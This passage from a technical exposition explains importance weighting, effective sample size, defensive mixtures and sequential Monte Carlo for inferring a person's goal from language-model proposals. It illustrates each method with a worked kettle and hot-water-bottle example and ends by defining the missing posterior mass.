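| Hot-water bottle | .0300 | .009 | 3.33 | 0.9 | 3.00 |
| Descaling | .0015 | .001 | 1.50 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to 4.99, so the bottle's share is 3.00 / 4.99 = .601, which is the true posterior. These figures are averages over many batches of 100 draws, but an assistant in a kitchen has only one batch.

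### What the method guarantees

The average weight in a batch estimates the normalising constant p(a), which is .0499 here. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated batches equals p(a) for any number of draws. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) state this guarantee for text drawn from a language model in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*. They also state a weaker guarantee, that the estimated posterior is consistent, so it converges to the true posterior as the number of draws grows.

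With few draws, the estimated posterior is biased, because it divides one random quantity by another and the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages. With a single draw, whichever goal comes up gets an estimated probability of 1, so over many repetitions the estimates for the hot-water bottle average .009, which is the language model's uncorrected proposal rate. With 100 draws the average estimate rises to about .41, and with 1,000 it comes within .02 of the true .601. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) note in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* that the bias generally shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of draws.

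An unbiased estimate can still be far off in most batches. About 40% of batches of 100 contain no hot-water bottle, and their average weight is about .019. The average weight is typically .052 in a batch with one bottle and .085 in a batch with two. These errors average out over many batches, but that doesn't help much when a system draws only one.

All these guarantees require q(g|a) to be above zero for every goal whose prior times likelihood is above zero (the support condition). If the model never proposes the hot-water bottle, the weights of the other four goals add up to a normalising constant of .0199, and the estimated probability of tea converges to the wrong value, .0100 / .0199 = .503. Xefteri and colleagues call the missing entry a "false zero" and point out that further sampling can't correct it.

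The condition doesn't limit how many draws the estimate needs. A model that proposes the bottle once in a billion draws satisfies it, and the estimate would eventually be right, but only after more draws than an assistant has time to make.

### The effective sample size

Large differences between weights make a batch less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size measures the loss as the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026), in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, give the usual formula:

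ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is n if all n weights are equal, and about 1 if one weight is much larger than the others combined. For the kettle, the average weight is .0499 and the average squared weight is .1027, so 100 draws have an effective sample size of about 100 × .0499² / .1027 = 2.4.

An example batch shows why the figure is so low. Suppose it contains 70 suggestions of tea, 25 of coffee, four of noodles and one of the hot-water bottle. The single hot-water bottle suggestion has 64% of the total weight, so the estimated probability of that goal is .64. If that draw had been another tea, the estimate would have been zero, and if one of the teas had been a second bottle, it would have been .79. If the single bottle draw had been descaling instead, the estimate for descaling would have been .45, fifteen times its true probability.

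The formula can mislead when a system applies it to its own batch, as is usual. A batch of 71 teas, 25 coffees and four noodles has a high effective sample size, 79, because it contains neither of the goals with large weights, so its weights are all small and similar. More than a third of batches of 100 miss both of these goals.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a related result about another common check, which stops sampling when the variance estimated from the draws is small. For any tolerance, this condition will probably be met within a fixed number of draws, however badly the proposals fit. They had no proof for self-normalised checks, which include the effective sample size, but the kettle example shows how such a check can fail in the same way.

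Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest measuring the largest weight as a share of the total, averaging this share over many repeated batches, and accepting the batch size only if the average falls below a threshold such as .01. For batches of 100 in the kettle example, the average is about .34, so the check would correctly reject that size. The repetitions require many more draws, though, and the check can still fail. They construct a case where it does, in which one outcome has about half of the target probability but is proposed so rarely that most batches never include it.

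### Narrow proposals and broad proposals

An importance weight divides by the proposal rate, so a rate close to zero can make the weight huge. A proposal distribution that is too narrow, such as one concentrated on tea and coffee, therefore produces a few huge weights at unpredictable times. One that is too broad uses many draws on goals with little or no posterior probability, but no weight gets very large.

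For example, suppose a system ignores the language model and picks evenly from a list of 100 goals, 95 of which are impossible and get a weight of zero. Its effective sample size is 2.4 per 100 draws, the same as the language model's. If the list had only 20 goals, including the same five possible ones, the figure would be about 12. The language model's effective sample size is low because it puts 99% of its suggestions on three plausible goals that together hold only 37% of the posterior.

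Useless draws are also easier to detect from the batch than narrow proposals. They appear as zeros, so the system can tell that it needs more draws, whereas narrow proposals show no sign of a problem until a bottle happens to turn up. Hesterberg therefore recommends a proposal distribution that is large where it matters most but "not too small anywhere".

### How many draws are needed

Chatterjee and Diaconis relate the number of draws to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to the proposal distribution:

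D = Σ p(g|a) · log( p(g|a) / q(g|a) )

The logarithm is the natural one. For each goal, it measures how far the model under-proposes that goal, and it is negative if the model over-proposes it. The sum averages these values, weighted by the posterior. D is zero when the proposals match the posterior exactly and positive otherwise. They show that about exp(D) draws are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the logarithms cluster tightly around their average.

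In the kettle example, the hot-water bottle contributes .601 × log(.601 / .009) = 2.53, and the other goals bring the total down to 2.30. Since exp(2.30) is about 10, the rule seems to give a sample size of only ten, but that can't be enough because fewer than one in ten batches of that size include the hot-water bottle.

The condition about clustering explains the gap. If s is the typical spread of the logarithms around their average, the theorem puts the necessary number of draws between about exp(D − s) and exp(D + s). In the large systems Chatterjee and Diaconis had in mind, D is much bigger than s, so on a logarithmic scale the range is narrow compared with D. In repeated coin tosses, for example, D grows with the number of tosses and s only with its square root. In the kettle example s is about 2.5, which is larger than D, and the range runs from less than one draw to about 117.

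The average, D, is low because the model over-proposes tea and coffee, which makes their logarithms negative, and the two make up 32% of the posterior. Although this lowers D, the extra tea suggestions don't compensate for the shortage of bottle suggestions.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The condition concerns a goal drawn from the true posterior, and the ratio of its posterior probability to its proposal rate. The estimate of the normalising constant converges if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of draws from the proposal distribution. The theorem concerns limits, so it gives only a rough guide to a single problem. Here, a goal drawn from the posterior would be the bottle 60% of the time, and the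 bottle's ratio is .601 / .009 = 67, which suggests that the system needs many times 67 draws.

Another theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis gives a similar answer if the system only needs to know how probable the bottle is. It uses the divergence from the posterior restricted to that one goal, which is log(1 / .009), so the threshold is 1 / .009 = 111 draws. There is no spread around the average because only one goal is involved. A batch of 111 draws contains one bottle on average, and a useful estimate needs many more. By the standard large-sample formula for weighted averages, the system would need about 2,700 draws to reduce the typical error in the bottle's probability to .05. It would need about 96 if it could draw from the posterior itself.

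### Weighting and merging duplicates

With only five goals, merging the duplicates, as Ellis does, takes far less work than weighting them. Once the merged list contains tea, coffee, noodles and the hot-water bottle, the bottle's probability is .0300 / .0484 = .62.

Merging stops working when there are too many goals for most of them to appear in a batch. Suppose the hot-water bottle covers fifty goals, such as warming a child's bed or easing a sore back, that split its prior and proposal rate equally. Each goal then has a prior of .001, a product of .0006 and a proposal rate of .00018, and a typical batch of 100 contains one of them. A merged list of tea, coffee, noodles and that one goal gives the hot-water bottle a probability of only .0006 / .0190 = .03, because the list omits the other 49 goals.

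The importance weight is .0006 / .00018 = 3.33, the same as before the split, so the weighted estimate for hot-water bottles of all kinds is still .64 in that batch. The low proposal rate implies that many similar goals were not sampled, and the weight accounts for them. Such a batch doesn't identify which of the fifty goals the person has, but it is enough for the system to fetch the bottle.

Merging removes the effect of the language model's proposal rate only for goals the model suggests often enough to be certain to appear on the list. A rare goal's chance of appearing is roughly proportional to its proposal rate, so among rare goals the candidate set is still biased toward those the model proposes more often.

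### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg's remedy for narrow proposals is the defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share of the draws, λ, from a distribution that covers every possibility and the rest from the original proposal distribution. For the kettle, the system could take half its draws from the language model and half from a flat distribution that picks each of the five goals 20% of the time. The model proposes the hot-water bottle at a rate of .009, so the mixture proposes it at a rate of .5 × .009 + .5 × .20 = .1045.

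Every draw gets a weight based on the combined rate, whichever source it came from. A bottle gets a weight of .0300 / .1045 = .287, and a tea gets .0100 / .45 = .022. Weighting the bottles the model proposes by the model's own rate would bring back the weight of 3.33. With combined rates, the effective sample size rises to about 27 per 100 draws.

| Where the draws come from | Average bottle draws in 100 | Bottle's weight divided by the average weight | Effective sample size per 100 draws |
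|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.9 | 66.8 | 2.4 |
| 90% model, 10% flat | 2.8 | 21.4 | 7.7 |
| Half model, half flat | 10.5 | 5.8 | 27 |
| Flat alone | 20 | 3.0 | 48 |
| Half model, half prior | 3.0 | 20.4 | 8.0 |

In Hesterberg's version, the covering distribution is the target itself, which guarantees that no draw counts for more than 1/λ times the average. He tested it by estimating the mean of a bell curve from forty draws centred 2.3 standard deviations away from it. With all the draws off-centre, the normalised estimate had a mean squared error of .68. Taking 10% of the draws from the correct curve reduced this to .115, and taking half reduced it to .032, close to the .025 of ordinary sampling. A goal-inference system can't use this version directly, because its target is the posterior, which is the distribution it is trying to find a way to draw from.

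Hesterberg generally sets λ between .1 and .5 and reports that results are not very sensitive to λ unless it is close to zero. The kettle example is more sensitive, as the table shows, because the model's proposals are so poor that nearly all the useful draws come from the flat half. He recommends a larger λ for such cases.

A flat distribution does well here because there are only five goals. When goals can't be listed, a flat distribution isn't possible, since no distribution gives equal positive probability to an unlimited number of goals. A partial substitute is a long list built by a program, for instance by pairing every verb with every object in the room. But if the list has more than 111 entries, the flat half of the mixture proposes the bottle at a lower rate than the model's own .009, and the mixture is less efficient than the model alone. The effective sample size can't fall by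 more than half, because the model still supplies half the draws. The mixture also ensures that every goal on the list satisfies the support condition.

The prior is a better substitute when a system can draw from it. If half the draws come from the prior, a goal's combined rate is at least half its prior, so its weight is at most twice its likelihood. Likelihoods can't exceed 1, so no weight exceeds 2, however many goals there are. For the kettle, this mixture gives an effective sample size of 8 per 100 draws. Household records could supply such a prior. A language model that proposes goals without seeing the behaviour only approximates the prior, so the limit on the weights is only as accurate as that approximation.

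### Smoothing extreme weights

A system can also keep its proposals and change their weights, most simply by capping them. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule by Ionides that limits each weight to √n times the average weight in the batch. In the typical kettle batch with one bottle, the average is .052, so the cap is .52. The bottle's weight falls from 3.33 to .52, and its estimated probability drops from .64 to .22. Capping makes the estimate vary less from batch to batch, but moves it back towards what the language model suggested.

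Vehtari and colleagues propose a gentler method, Pareto smoothing. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for the extreme values of a sample, to the largest weights (20 in a batch of 100). It then replaces those weights with the values the fitted curve predicts for the largest, second largest and so on, capped at the largest original weight. The replacements keep more of the differences between extreme weights than a single cap does, so they usually introduce less bias. Vehtari and colleagues accept the remaining bias in exchange for lower variance.

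The fit also yields a shape parameter, k̂, that measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. When k̂ is below .5, the weights have finite variance and ordinary importance sampling is usually adequate, although its error grows as k̂ approaches .5. Between .5 and about .7, smoothed estimates remain useful in the paper's simulations, and above .7 the paper recommends warning the user. In the kind of problem it studies, where the possibilities are continuous and the variance can be infinite, plain weighted estimates still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

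Pareto smoothing is poorly suited to the kettle example. The 20 largest weights in the typical batch belong to one bottle, four noodles and fifteen coffees, and they take only three different values, so there is no smooth tail to fit. The bottle's large weight is also correct, and shrinking it removes evidence that the batch contained only by luck. Neither method can correct for a batch with no bottle. Smoothing makes more sense when there are thousands of goals with a wide range of weights.

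Tan and colleagues tested whether smoothing helps in sequential Monte Carlo, which moves from the proposals to the target through a series of intermediate distributions. They found little benefit, because the small steps between distributions already controlled the variance.

### Weighting text from language models

Researchers use importance weights to make language models follow distributions that the models can't sample from directly. Xefteri and colleagues wanted sentences with a specified grammatical structure. Their prior is a language model's probability for the sentence, their likelihood is a parser's probability that the sentence has the required structure, and their proposals come from a language model steered by a grammatical tagger. Importance weighting, combined with resampling at each step of the sentence, raised a score for matching the structure from 12.31 to 93.69 out of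 100 for the small model GPT2-large, with no loss of fluency. The high scores required a well-chosen proposal distribution.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use weights to combine several models or prompts. In one demonstration, they looked for completions that were probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities one word-fragment at a time favoured bland completions such as "a great guy", because each fragment was likely under both prompts. Comparing whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". Generic answers come up too often here, as tea does, and dividing by how often the proposals produce each completion corrects for this. Chan and colleagues also require the support condition, and report that larger samples could improve the combined model's performance on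 real tasks.

Researchers also use importance weighting to estimate how often a model produces rare outputs, including harmful ones. In *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any proposals that meet the support condition, but that its variance may be higher or lower than that of simply sampling the model. The variance is lowest when the proposals produce each output in proportion to its contribution to the quantity being estimated. For the kettle, if goals were proposed in proportion to prior times likelihood, every weight would equal .0499 and a single draw would give the normalising constant exactly. Re and colleagues added a correction that reduced the variance of an existing importance-sampling estimate by a median of 12%, which they equate to about 900,000 extra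 generations. A laboratory has time to draw samples of that size, but an assistant has to answer in seconds.

These systems can compute the probability of the exact text they drew, under both the target and the proposals. Goal inference lacks this advantage because a goal has many wordings. Dividing by the probability of only one wording makes the denominator too small and the weight too large.

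## Weighting goals when the model's probabilities cannot be read

The kettle table lists the proposal rates that importance weights need, but a working system has to obtain them itself. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole reply, but the system often can't access them, and even when it can, the product may not be the proposal rate.

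### Why the proposal rate is hard to compute

The company that runs the model may not reveal its token probabilities. Ellis had this problem with GPT-4 in 2023, although OpenAI did provide them for an older model, code-davinci-002. A system can instead send the same prompt many times and count how often each goal appears, but this is slow for rare goals. Estimating the hot-water bottle's rate of .009 to within about a fifth of its value takes roughly 2,750 requests.

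Many models also write a passage of reasoning, r, before they answer, and the user may never see it. Different passages can lead to the same answer, so the proposal rate is a sum over all of them:

q(g|a) = Σ q(r|a) · q(g|r, a)

Suppose the model's reasoning about the kettle and the towel mentions bedtime 1% of the time. The model proposes a hot-water bottle 80% of the time when the reasoning mentions bedtime and 0.1% of the time when it doesn't, so the overall proposal rate is .01 × .80 + .99 × .001, or about .009. A system that uses the probability of the answer given the reasoning before it gets either .80 or .001, and so gives the bottle a weight of .0375 or 30 instead of the correct 3.33. Real reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the sum over all possible reasoning has far too many terms to compute.

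Ellis requested ten rules in one reply because this produced more varied rules than repeated single requests, without lowering their quality. But the items in a list are not independent draws. A goal that is rare as a single answer may appear quite often in lists of ten, in which case dividing by its single-answer rate overcorrects. If one list names all five goals in the kettle example, the single-answer weights give the hot-water bottle a probability of .68 and descaling .30, ten times its true value.

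A goal can also be worded in many ways, and dividing by the probability of just one wording makes the goal's weight too large. If thirty phrases for filling a hot-water bottle share its rate of .009 equally, each has probability .0003, and dividing by that gives a weight of 100 instead of 3.33. This distorts the comparison between goals when it inflates some weights more than others, as when a model has one stock phrase for making tea and dozens for a less usual goal.

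### Scoring each distinct goal once

Ellis's workaround, which scores each distinct hypothesis once by its prior times its likelihood, is closer to importance weighting than it looks. Suppose a goal comes up m times in n draws, and the system uses m/n as its estimate of the proposal rate. The total weight of those m draws is

m · p(g) · p(a|g) / (m/n) = n · p(g) · p(a|g)

Removing duplicates gives the same answer as importance weighting with proposal rates estimated from counts in the batch. Each goal's count cancels when the weights of its copies are added, leaving its prior times its likelihood, multiplied by a constant that is the same for every goal.

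This removes errors of rate among the listed goals but not errors of omission, because a goal with a count of zero has no entry to score. In the kettle example, 40% of batches of 100 lack the hot-water bottle and so give it a probability of zero. The rest give it about .62, so the average over all batches is .37, compared with the true value of .601.

Ellis tested the method on the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and rate how likely other numbers are to follow it. The ratings came from eight people in an earlier study. Given the same examples, code-davinci-002 proposed rules in English and translated each one into a Python program that checked which numbers from 1 to 100 obeyed the rule. Ellis computed the likelihood by assuming that the examples were picked uniformly at random from the numbers that obey the rule, apart from occasional mistakes, which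 favours narrow rules that fit the examples. Seven numbers up to 100 are powers of two and fifty are even, so the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 are about 2,600 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers".

Ellis compared two priors. The pretrained prior was the probability that a small language model, CodeGen 350M, assigned to the text of the rule. The tuned prior scored features of the rule's meaning, with parameters fitted to human ratings other than the ones it had to predict. With 50 to 100 proposals, the pretrained prior matched people's ratings fairly well and the tuned prior matched them very closely. The match was much worse when the system wrote its rules in Python instead of English. The original Bayesian model of the game had considered more than 5,000 rules, so good proposals greatly reduced the computation needed.

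Because code-davinci-002's probabilities were available, Ellis could compare removing duplicates with importance weighting. With 100 proposals and a tuned prior, removing duplicates matched people's ratings as well or slightly better. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because the comparison measured agreement with the average of eight people, not with an exact posterior. The quality of the proposals may also have mattered more than the weighting. When Ellis used an open model, LLaMA 2 70B, to propose rules, the match was worse with few proposals but nearly as good with many.

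### Merging different wordings

Removing exact duplicates leaves paraphrases on the list. Suppose the candidate set for the kettle contains "make tea", "brew a cup of tea" and "put the kettle on for a cuppa" as separate entries, each with tea's full prior of .50. Tea's prior times likelihood is then counted three times, and the scores add up to .0699 instead of .0499. The hot-water bottle's probability falls from .601 to .0300 / .0699 = .429, the same as the total for the three tea entries. An assistant that looked only at the top entry would still fetch the bottle, but one that added up the tea entries would find tea and the bottle tied.

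Whether this happens depends on what the prior describes. Ellis's pretrained prior assigned a probability to each piece of text, so each wording of a rule had its own share of the probability, and removing identical strings was enough. If the prior comes from household records, it describes goals, so the system has to merge different wordings of a goal or divide the goal's prior among them. But a prior over text can be highly sensitive to phrasing, as the pretrained prior was in Ellis's second experiment, on logical rules about coloured shapes. Tuning the prior was critical in that experiment. With the tuned prior and 100 proposals per round, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's answers.

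Merging too much is also a mistake. If the system treats coffee as another wording of tea and keeps only tea's prior, coffee's share is lost and the bottle's probability rises to .683. Merging them into "make a hot drink" would be harmless if the new entry had their combined prior of .80, though the merged goal would no longer specify which drink to prepare.

A system can ask a language model whether two phrases mean the same thing, or it can compare what they imply. An inverse planner, for example, could merge two phrases that it translates into the same end state, such as a cup of tea on the table. How finely to divide the goals depends on what the assistant has to do. An assistant can fetch a hot-water bottle from the cupboard without knowing why someone wants to fill it, but the reason matters when choosing which bed to put it in.

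### Random weights that are right on average

The importance weights in the kettle example depend only on the goal, so every draw of tea counts the same. Two draws of the same goal can also have different weights, provided that the weights are right on average. *Nested Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (2015) states this condition, called proper weighting. In terms of goals, a randomly drawn goal G with a random weight W, which can't be negative, is properly weighted if this holds for every function f:

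average of W · f(G) = Σ f(g) · p(g) · p(a|g)

For example, let f be one for the hot-water bottle and zero for everything else. The condition then requires each draw to add .0300 to the bottle's weight on average, though a single draw may add much more or nothing. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) explains why this is enough. As the number of draws grows, the random errors average out in both the goal's total weight and the sum of all the weights, so the first divided by the second converges to the goal's posterior probability.

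This gives a way to deal with hidden reasoning without computing the sum over every passage. The system records the reasoning r that preceded the goal and uses the weight

W = p(g) · p(a|g) · m(r|g) / ( q(r|a) · q(g|r, a) )

Here, m(r|g) is the system's guess at the probability that reasoning r led to a proposal of g. When we average the weight over all the reasoning and goals that the model might produce, the denominator cancels, leaving the prior times the likelihood times the sum of m(r|g) over r. Any guess that makes this sum one for each goal therefore gives proper weights, unless it puts probability on reasoning that the model would never write or that could never lead to the goal. *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (2022) develops the general method, calling the guessing step meta-inference and using it to get an unbiased estimate of one divided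 by the proposal probability.

The table shows the bottle's weight under three guesses at how often reasoning about bedtime lies behind a proposal of the bottle.

| Guess | Weight if the reasoning mentions bedtime (8 draws in 1,000) | Weight if it doesn't (1 draw in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 89%, the true share | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 15 |
| 1%, the share before the model answers | .0375 | 30 |

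The weights average .0300 per draw under all three guesses. The true share gives the same weight every time, and worse guesses give more variable weights. The last row sets m(r|g) equal to q(r|a), so the probability of the reasoning cancels and the system only has to divide by q(g|r, a), the probability of the answer given the reasoning. The weights of .0375 and 30 are therefore right on average, even though they are wrong for any single draw.

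This simple version requires every passage of reasoning that the model might write to leave every possible goal some chance of being the answer. The support condition is weaker, requiring only that some passage could lead to each goal. Even when the stricter requirement holds, nearly all of the bottle's average weight comes from the rare draws in which the model reasons about something else but then names the bottle. Only about 9% of batches of 100 draws contain such a draw.

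The same formula works for wordings if r stands for the phrase instead of the reasoning. The guess m then divides the goal's prior among its possible wordings. If the hot-water bottle has thirty equally likely phrases, each gets a thirtieth of the prior, and the correct weight is .0300 / 30 / .0003 = 3.33.

A system can also estimate the weight without seeing any probabilities, by counting repeated requests. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) use such counts in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* to make a model's text obey a rule. Their basic method draws tokens until one obeys the rule. If each draw has probability Z of giving an allowed token, the number of attempts is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. But one divided by the number of attempts overestimates Z on average. When Z is .5, for example, it averages .69. Their method needs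 Z itself, so it repeats the search at least once more and uses a formula that corrects the bias. They tested a faster version, which never tries a rejected token twice, on five tasks that included goal inference.

A goal's weight is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the rate at which the model proposes it. After drawing a goal, the system would keep asking until the same goal came up again, then multiply the prior times the likelihood by the number of further requests, which averages one divided by the proposal rate. Tea takes 1.4 requests on average and the hot-water bottle takes 111. This works even if the model's reasoning is hidden, but the system still has to recognise the same goal in different wording. The counting adds noise, which lowers the effective sample size in the kettle example from 2.4 to 1.2 per 100 draws.

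The average number of extra requests per draw equals the number of distinct goals the model can propose, because the average wait for a goal to be drawn again is one divided by its probability of being drawn. That number is only five in the kettle example but could be thousands in a real kitchen, and a system that stopped early would underestimate the weights of the rarest goals. The word-puzzle model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also uses random weights, but it has access to the probabilities in its own proposal process.

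### Revising hypotheses as evidence arrives

Most goal inference uses observations that arrive over time, such as a kettle and then, a minute later, a towel. Sequential Monte Carlo suits this because it keeps a pool of weighted hypotheses and updates it after each observation. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld et al., 2024) adapts the method to hypotheses written in English. After each new result, its system, LLM-SMC-S, asks GPT-4 Turbo to revise the hypotheses that explain the evidence worst and leaves the best ones unchanged. It then draws a new pool, weights it, and resamples, which tends to drop hypotheses with low weights and copy those with high ones.

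In the kettle example, the pool of goals might contain making tea, coffee and noodles after the water boils. All three fit badly when the person picks up a towel, so the system would prompt the language model to revise "make tea" to fit the new action. The model might then suggest filling a hot-water bottle, which nothing before the towel had pointed to.

Each new hypothesis h′ gets the weight

w′ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · r(hᵢ|h′) · γ′(h′) / ( γ(hᵢ) · q(h′) )

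The sum runs over the n hypotheses hᵢ in the old pool, with weights wᵢ. For any hypothesis, γ is its prior times the likelihood of the earlier evidence, and γ′ also includes the likelihood of the newest result. The term r(hᵢ|h′) is a guess at which old hypothesis came before the new one, so it plays the same part as the guess about hidden reasoning. The system simply treats all strings up to a maximum length as equally likely.

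That leaves q(h′), which the system would normally have to get from the language model. In the paper's appendix, the program avoids this by collecting the current hypotheses and the model's revisions into a menu, then drawing the new pool uniformly from it. It requests the revisions at a temperature of zero, which makes the model's answers as repeatable as possible. The probability of drawing any entry is then one divided by the size of the menu, whatever the token probabilities were.

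The guess r is the same for every hypothesis, as are q and the terms for the old pool, so they all cancel when the weights are scaled to add up to one. Only γ′(h′), the prior times the likelihood of all the evidence so far, differs between entries. The system in effect scores each entry on the menu as Ellis does, with some extra randomness from drawing and resampling.

Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues prove that their weights are proper, but the proof requires the support condition, which *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (2026) also states for methods of this kind. A menu violates this condition because every absent hypothesis has a probability of zero. Over many runs, a hypothesis's average weight is therefore its correct weight multiplied by its chance of appearing on the menu. If the hot-water bottle appears on 60% of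 menus, its average weight is .018 instead of .0300.

A defensive mixture could fix this by taking some of the draws, such as a tenth, from the prior. If the menu lists only tea, coffee and noodles, the bottle would then appear in 0.5% of draws with a weight of 6, which restores the average of .0300. But six in ten batches of 100 draws would still contain no bottle.

The 2024 paper tested the method on two games. In Zendo, the player sees one arrangement of coloured blocks that obeys a hidden rule, such as "a blue and a red touch". The player then builds seven arrangements, learns whether each obeys the rule, and judges eight new ones. In ActiveACRE, the player works out which of eight objects set off a machine, then predicts the outcome for every combination of the objects. The table compares the methods using rules that allow no exceptions.

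| Method | Zendo, average score out of 8 | ActiveACRE, share of 20 tasks solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Language model plays directly | 4.60 | 0 |
| Fresh list of rules after each result | 6.01 | .10 |
| Fresh list, with refinement of the best rule | 6.18 | .15 |
| Sequential revision of a pool | 6.55 | .35 |
| People | 5.26 | not tested |

The ActiveACRE result is suggestive but uncertain, at seven tasks solved out of twenty against two or three. The sequential method's advantage in Zendo also depended on how many hypotheses the system could request. With one request for 15 rules per step, it and both fresh-list methods scored about 6.15, but it did better than they did with five requests. Both fresh-list methods also weight the candidate rules evenly before scoring them by prior times likelihood, so the gain probably comes from proposing better rules, not from weighting them more accurately.

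A variant with fuzzy rules, which allow exceptions, found the right rule less often, scoring only 5.35, but predicted people's pattern of errors much better. It explained 57% of the variation in human accuracy across the rules, compared with 10% for the stricter version.

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, apply the same method more widely, still with a menu and with GPT-4 as the main language model. They avoid models trained to reason before answering because, they argue, such training rewards a single best answer, while their method needs many plausible ones. This is a design choice, and they don't compare the two kinds of model.

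In one experiment, people and the system used examples to learn 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers. With five proposals, the system matched people's average accuracy across the procedures far better than a purpose-built search program that considered up to 500,000 candidates. The match was worse when the system processed all the examples at once instead of one after another.

Another experiment used the Number Game to study the effect of the order of evidence. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that guess even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which are all multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The system showed the same effect. It also anchored more strongly when its pool shrank from 70 hypotheses to 20, as people do when they have to remember other numbers at the same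 time.

These results support the method as an account of how people think, but they should concern anyone building an assistant. The order of the examples matters because the early ones determine which hypotheses are in the pool when the later ones arrive. It would not affect an exact posterior. An assistant with a small pool could settle on tea when the kettle boils and then fail to think of a hot-water bottle when the towel appears, although it might have thought of one if it had seen both at once.

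The experiment closest to goal inference tested a shopping assistant that asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. The assistant asked more informative questions than a language model prompted to do so directly, and was more likely to find the preferred product. However, the experiment used a fixed list of products and exact updates, so it did not test whether a language model can propose the right goal.

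Some systems use weights that their designers don't claim are correct. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) also keeps a population of hypotheses in words and has a language model revise them. It starts with nearly flat weights to encourage exploration, then gradually sharpens them until the best-supported hypotheses dominate. The paper describes this as "a pragmatic reweighting scheme rather than a formal SMC sampler". That may be good enough for finding one hypothesis that predicts well, but an assistant that acts only when it is 95% sure needs weights it can treat as probabilities.

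### Scores that depend on wording

Even with correct proposal weights, the wording of a hypothesis can affect its score. Xu compared two equivalent statistical programs and found that their weights differed by a factor of 6.1 when each lower bound on the marginal likelihood used one sample. With 2,000 samples, they still differed by a factor of 2.2.

Under the closer imitation of Domke's procedure, the factor rose from 1.9 with eight groups to 8.9 with 64. The centered form scored lower on some problems and higher on others, so always preferring one form would not help. The errors were large enough that when Xu wrote the main model in centered form, eight of the nine simpler models in the comparison scored above it, although the data supported each of them less.

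Xu also bounds how far such errors can move the final probabilities. If Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest log errors among the candidates, the total probability that shifts between candidates is at most tanh(Δ/4). An error common to every candidate has no effect, because it cancels when the system scales the scores to add up to one. For a factor of 6.1, the limit is about .42. If the phrasing of the hot-water bottle made its score 6.1 times too low while the other scores stayed the same, its probability would fall from .601 to .198, a shift of .403.

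This arithmetic applies to goals as well as to statistical models, because both kinds of system score candidates and scale the results. The factor of 6.1 does not apply to goals, because it comes from a particular approximation. Xu's experiments don't measure how much a language model's likelihood ratings vary with the wording of a goal, and the variation could be larger or smaller.

Xu's repair is also hard to apply to goals. It rewrites each program with templates known to preserve its meaning, checks each rewrite numerically, and keeps the highest score. For the main model in centered form, this brought the score almost up to the exact value and again ranked the model above all eight competitors. Taking the highest score is safe there because each score is a lower bound on the same true value. A language model's ratings can also be too high, so taking the highest would favour the wording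 it overrated most. Averaging the ratings of several wordings would be safer. Few paraphrases of a goal are exactly equivalent. "Make tea" and "make a pot of tea" call for slightly different actions, and no numerical check can settle whether to treat them as one goal.

Xu warns against using statistical tests to find equivalent programs, because the tests can merge models that differ, whereas missing an equivalence has no effect. The claim about missed equivalences relies on Domke's scheme, which keeps duplicates on purpose. In a system that gives each goal its own prior, a missed equivalence can lower the probability of the hot-water bottle goal to .429, so such a system has to try to merge equivalent goals and accept some mistakes.

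An inverse planner computes the same likelihood for "make tea" and "brew a cup of tea" if it translates both into the same end state. Wording then affects the score only through the translation, which can still go wrong. If the translator maps "put the kettle on for a cuppa" to the goal of having boiling water, the planner will treat boiling the kettle as the end of the plan and the trip to the bedroom as a detour.

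## What is lost when the true goal is never proposed

Weighting the draws and merging paraphrases improve the scores of the goals on the list, but a goal missing from the list still gets no probability. Renormalising hides the omission by scaling up the listed goals' probabilities until they sum to one. The size of the error depends on how much of the true posterior the list leaves out.

### Missing posterior mass

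Call the candidate set C. The missing posterior mass, M, is the share of the true posterior that belongs to goals outside it:

M = Σ p(g|a), summed over every goal g that is not in C

Suppose the language model, shown the kettle and the towel, proposes only tea, coffee and noodles. It omits the hot-water bottle, which has a true posterior of .601, and descaling, which has .030, so M, the total posterior of the omitted goals, is .631.

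To see what this does to the three goals that remain, write Z for the sum of prior times likelihood over all the goals, and Z_C for the same sum over the listed goals only. The listed goals hold a share 1 − M of the posterior, so Z_C / Z = 1 − M. The system divides by Z_C where Bayes' rule requires Z, and the probability it gives to a listed goal is therefore

p_C(g) = p(g) · p(a|g) / Z_C = p(g|a) / (1 − M)

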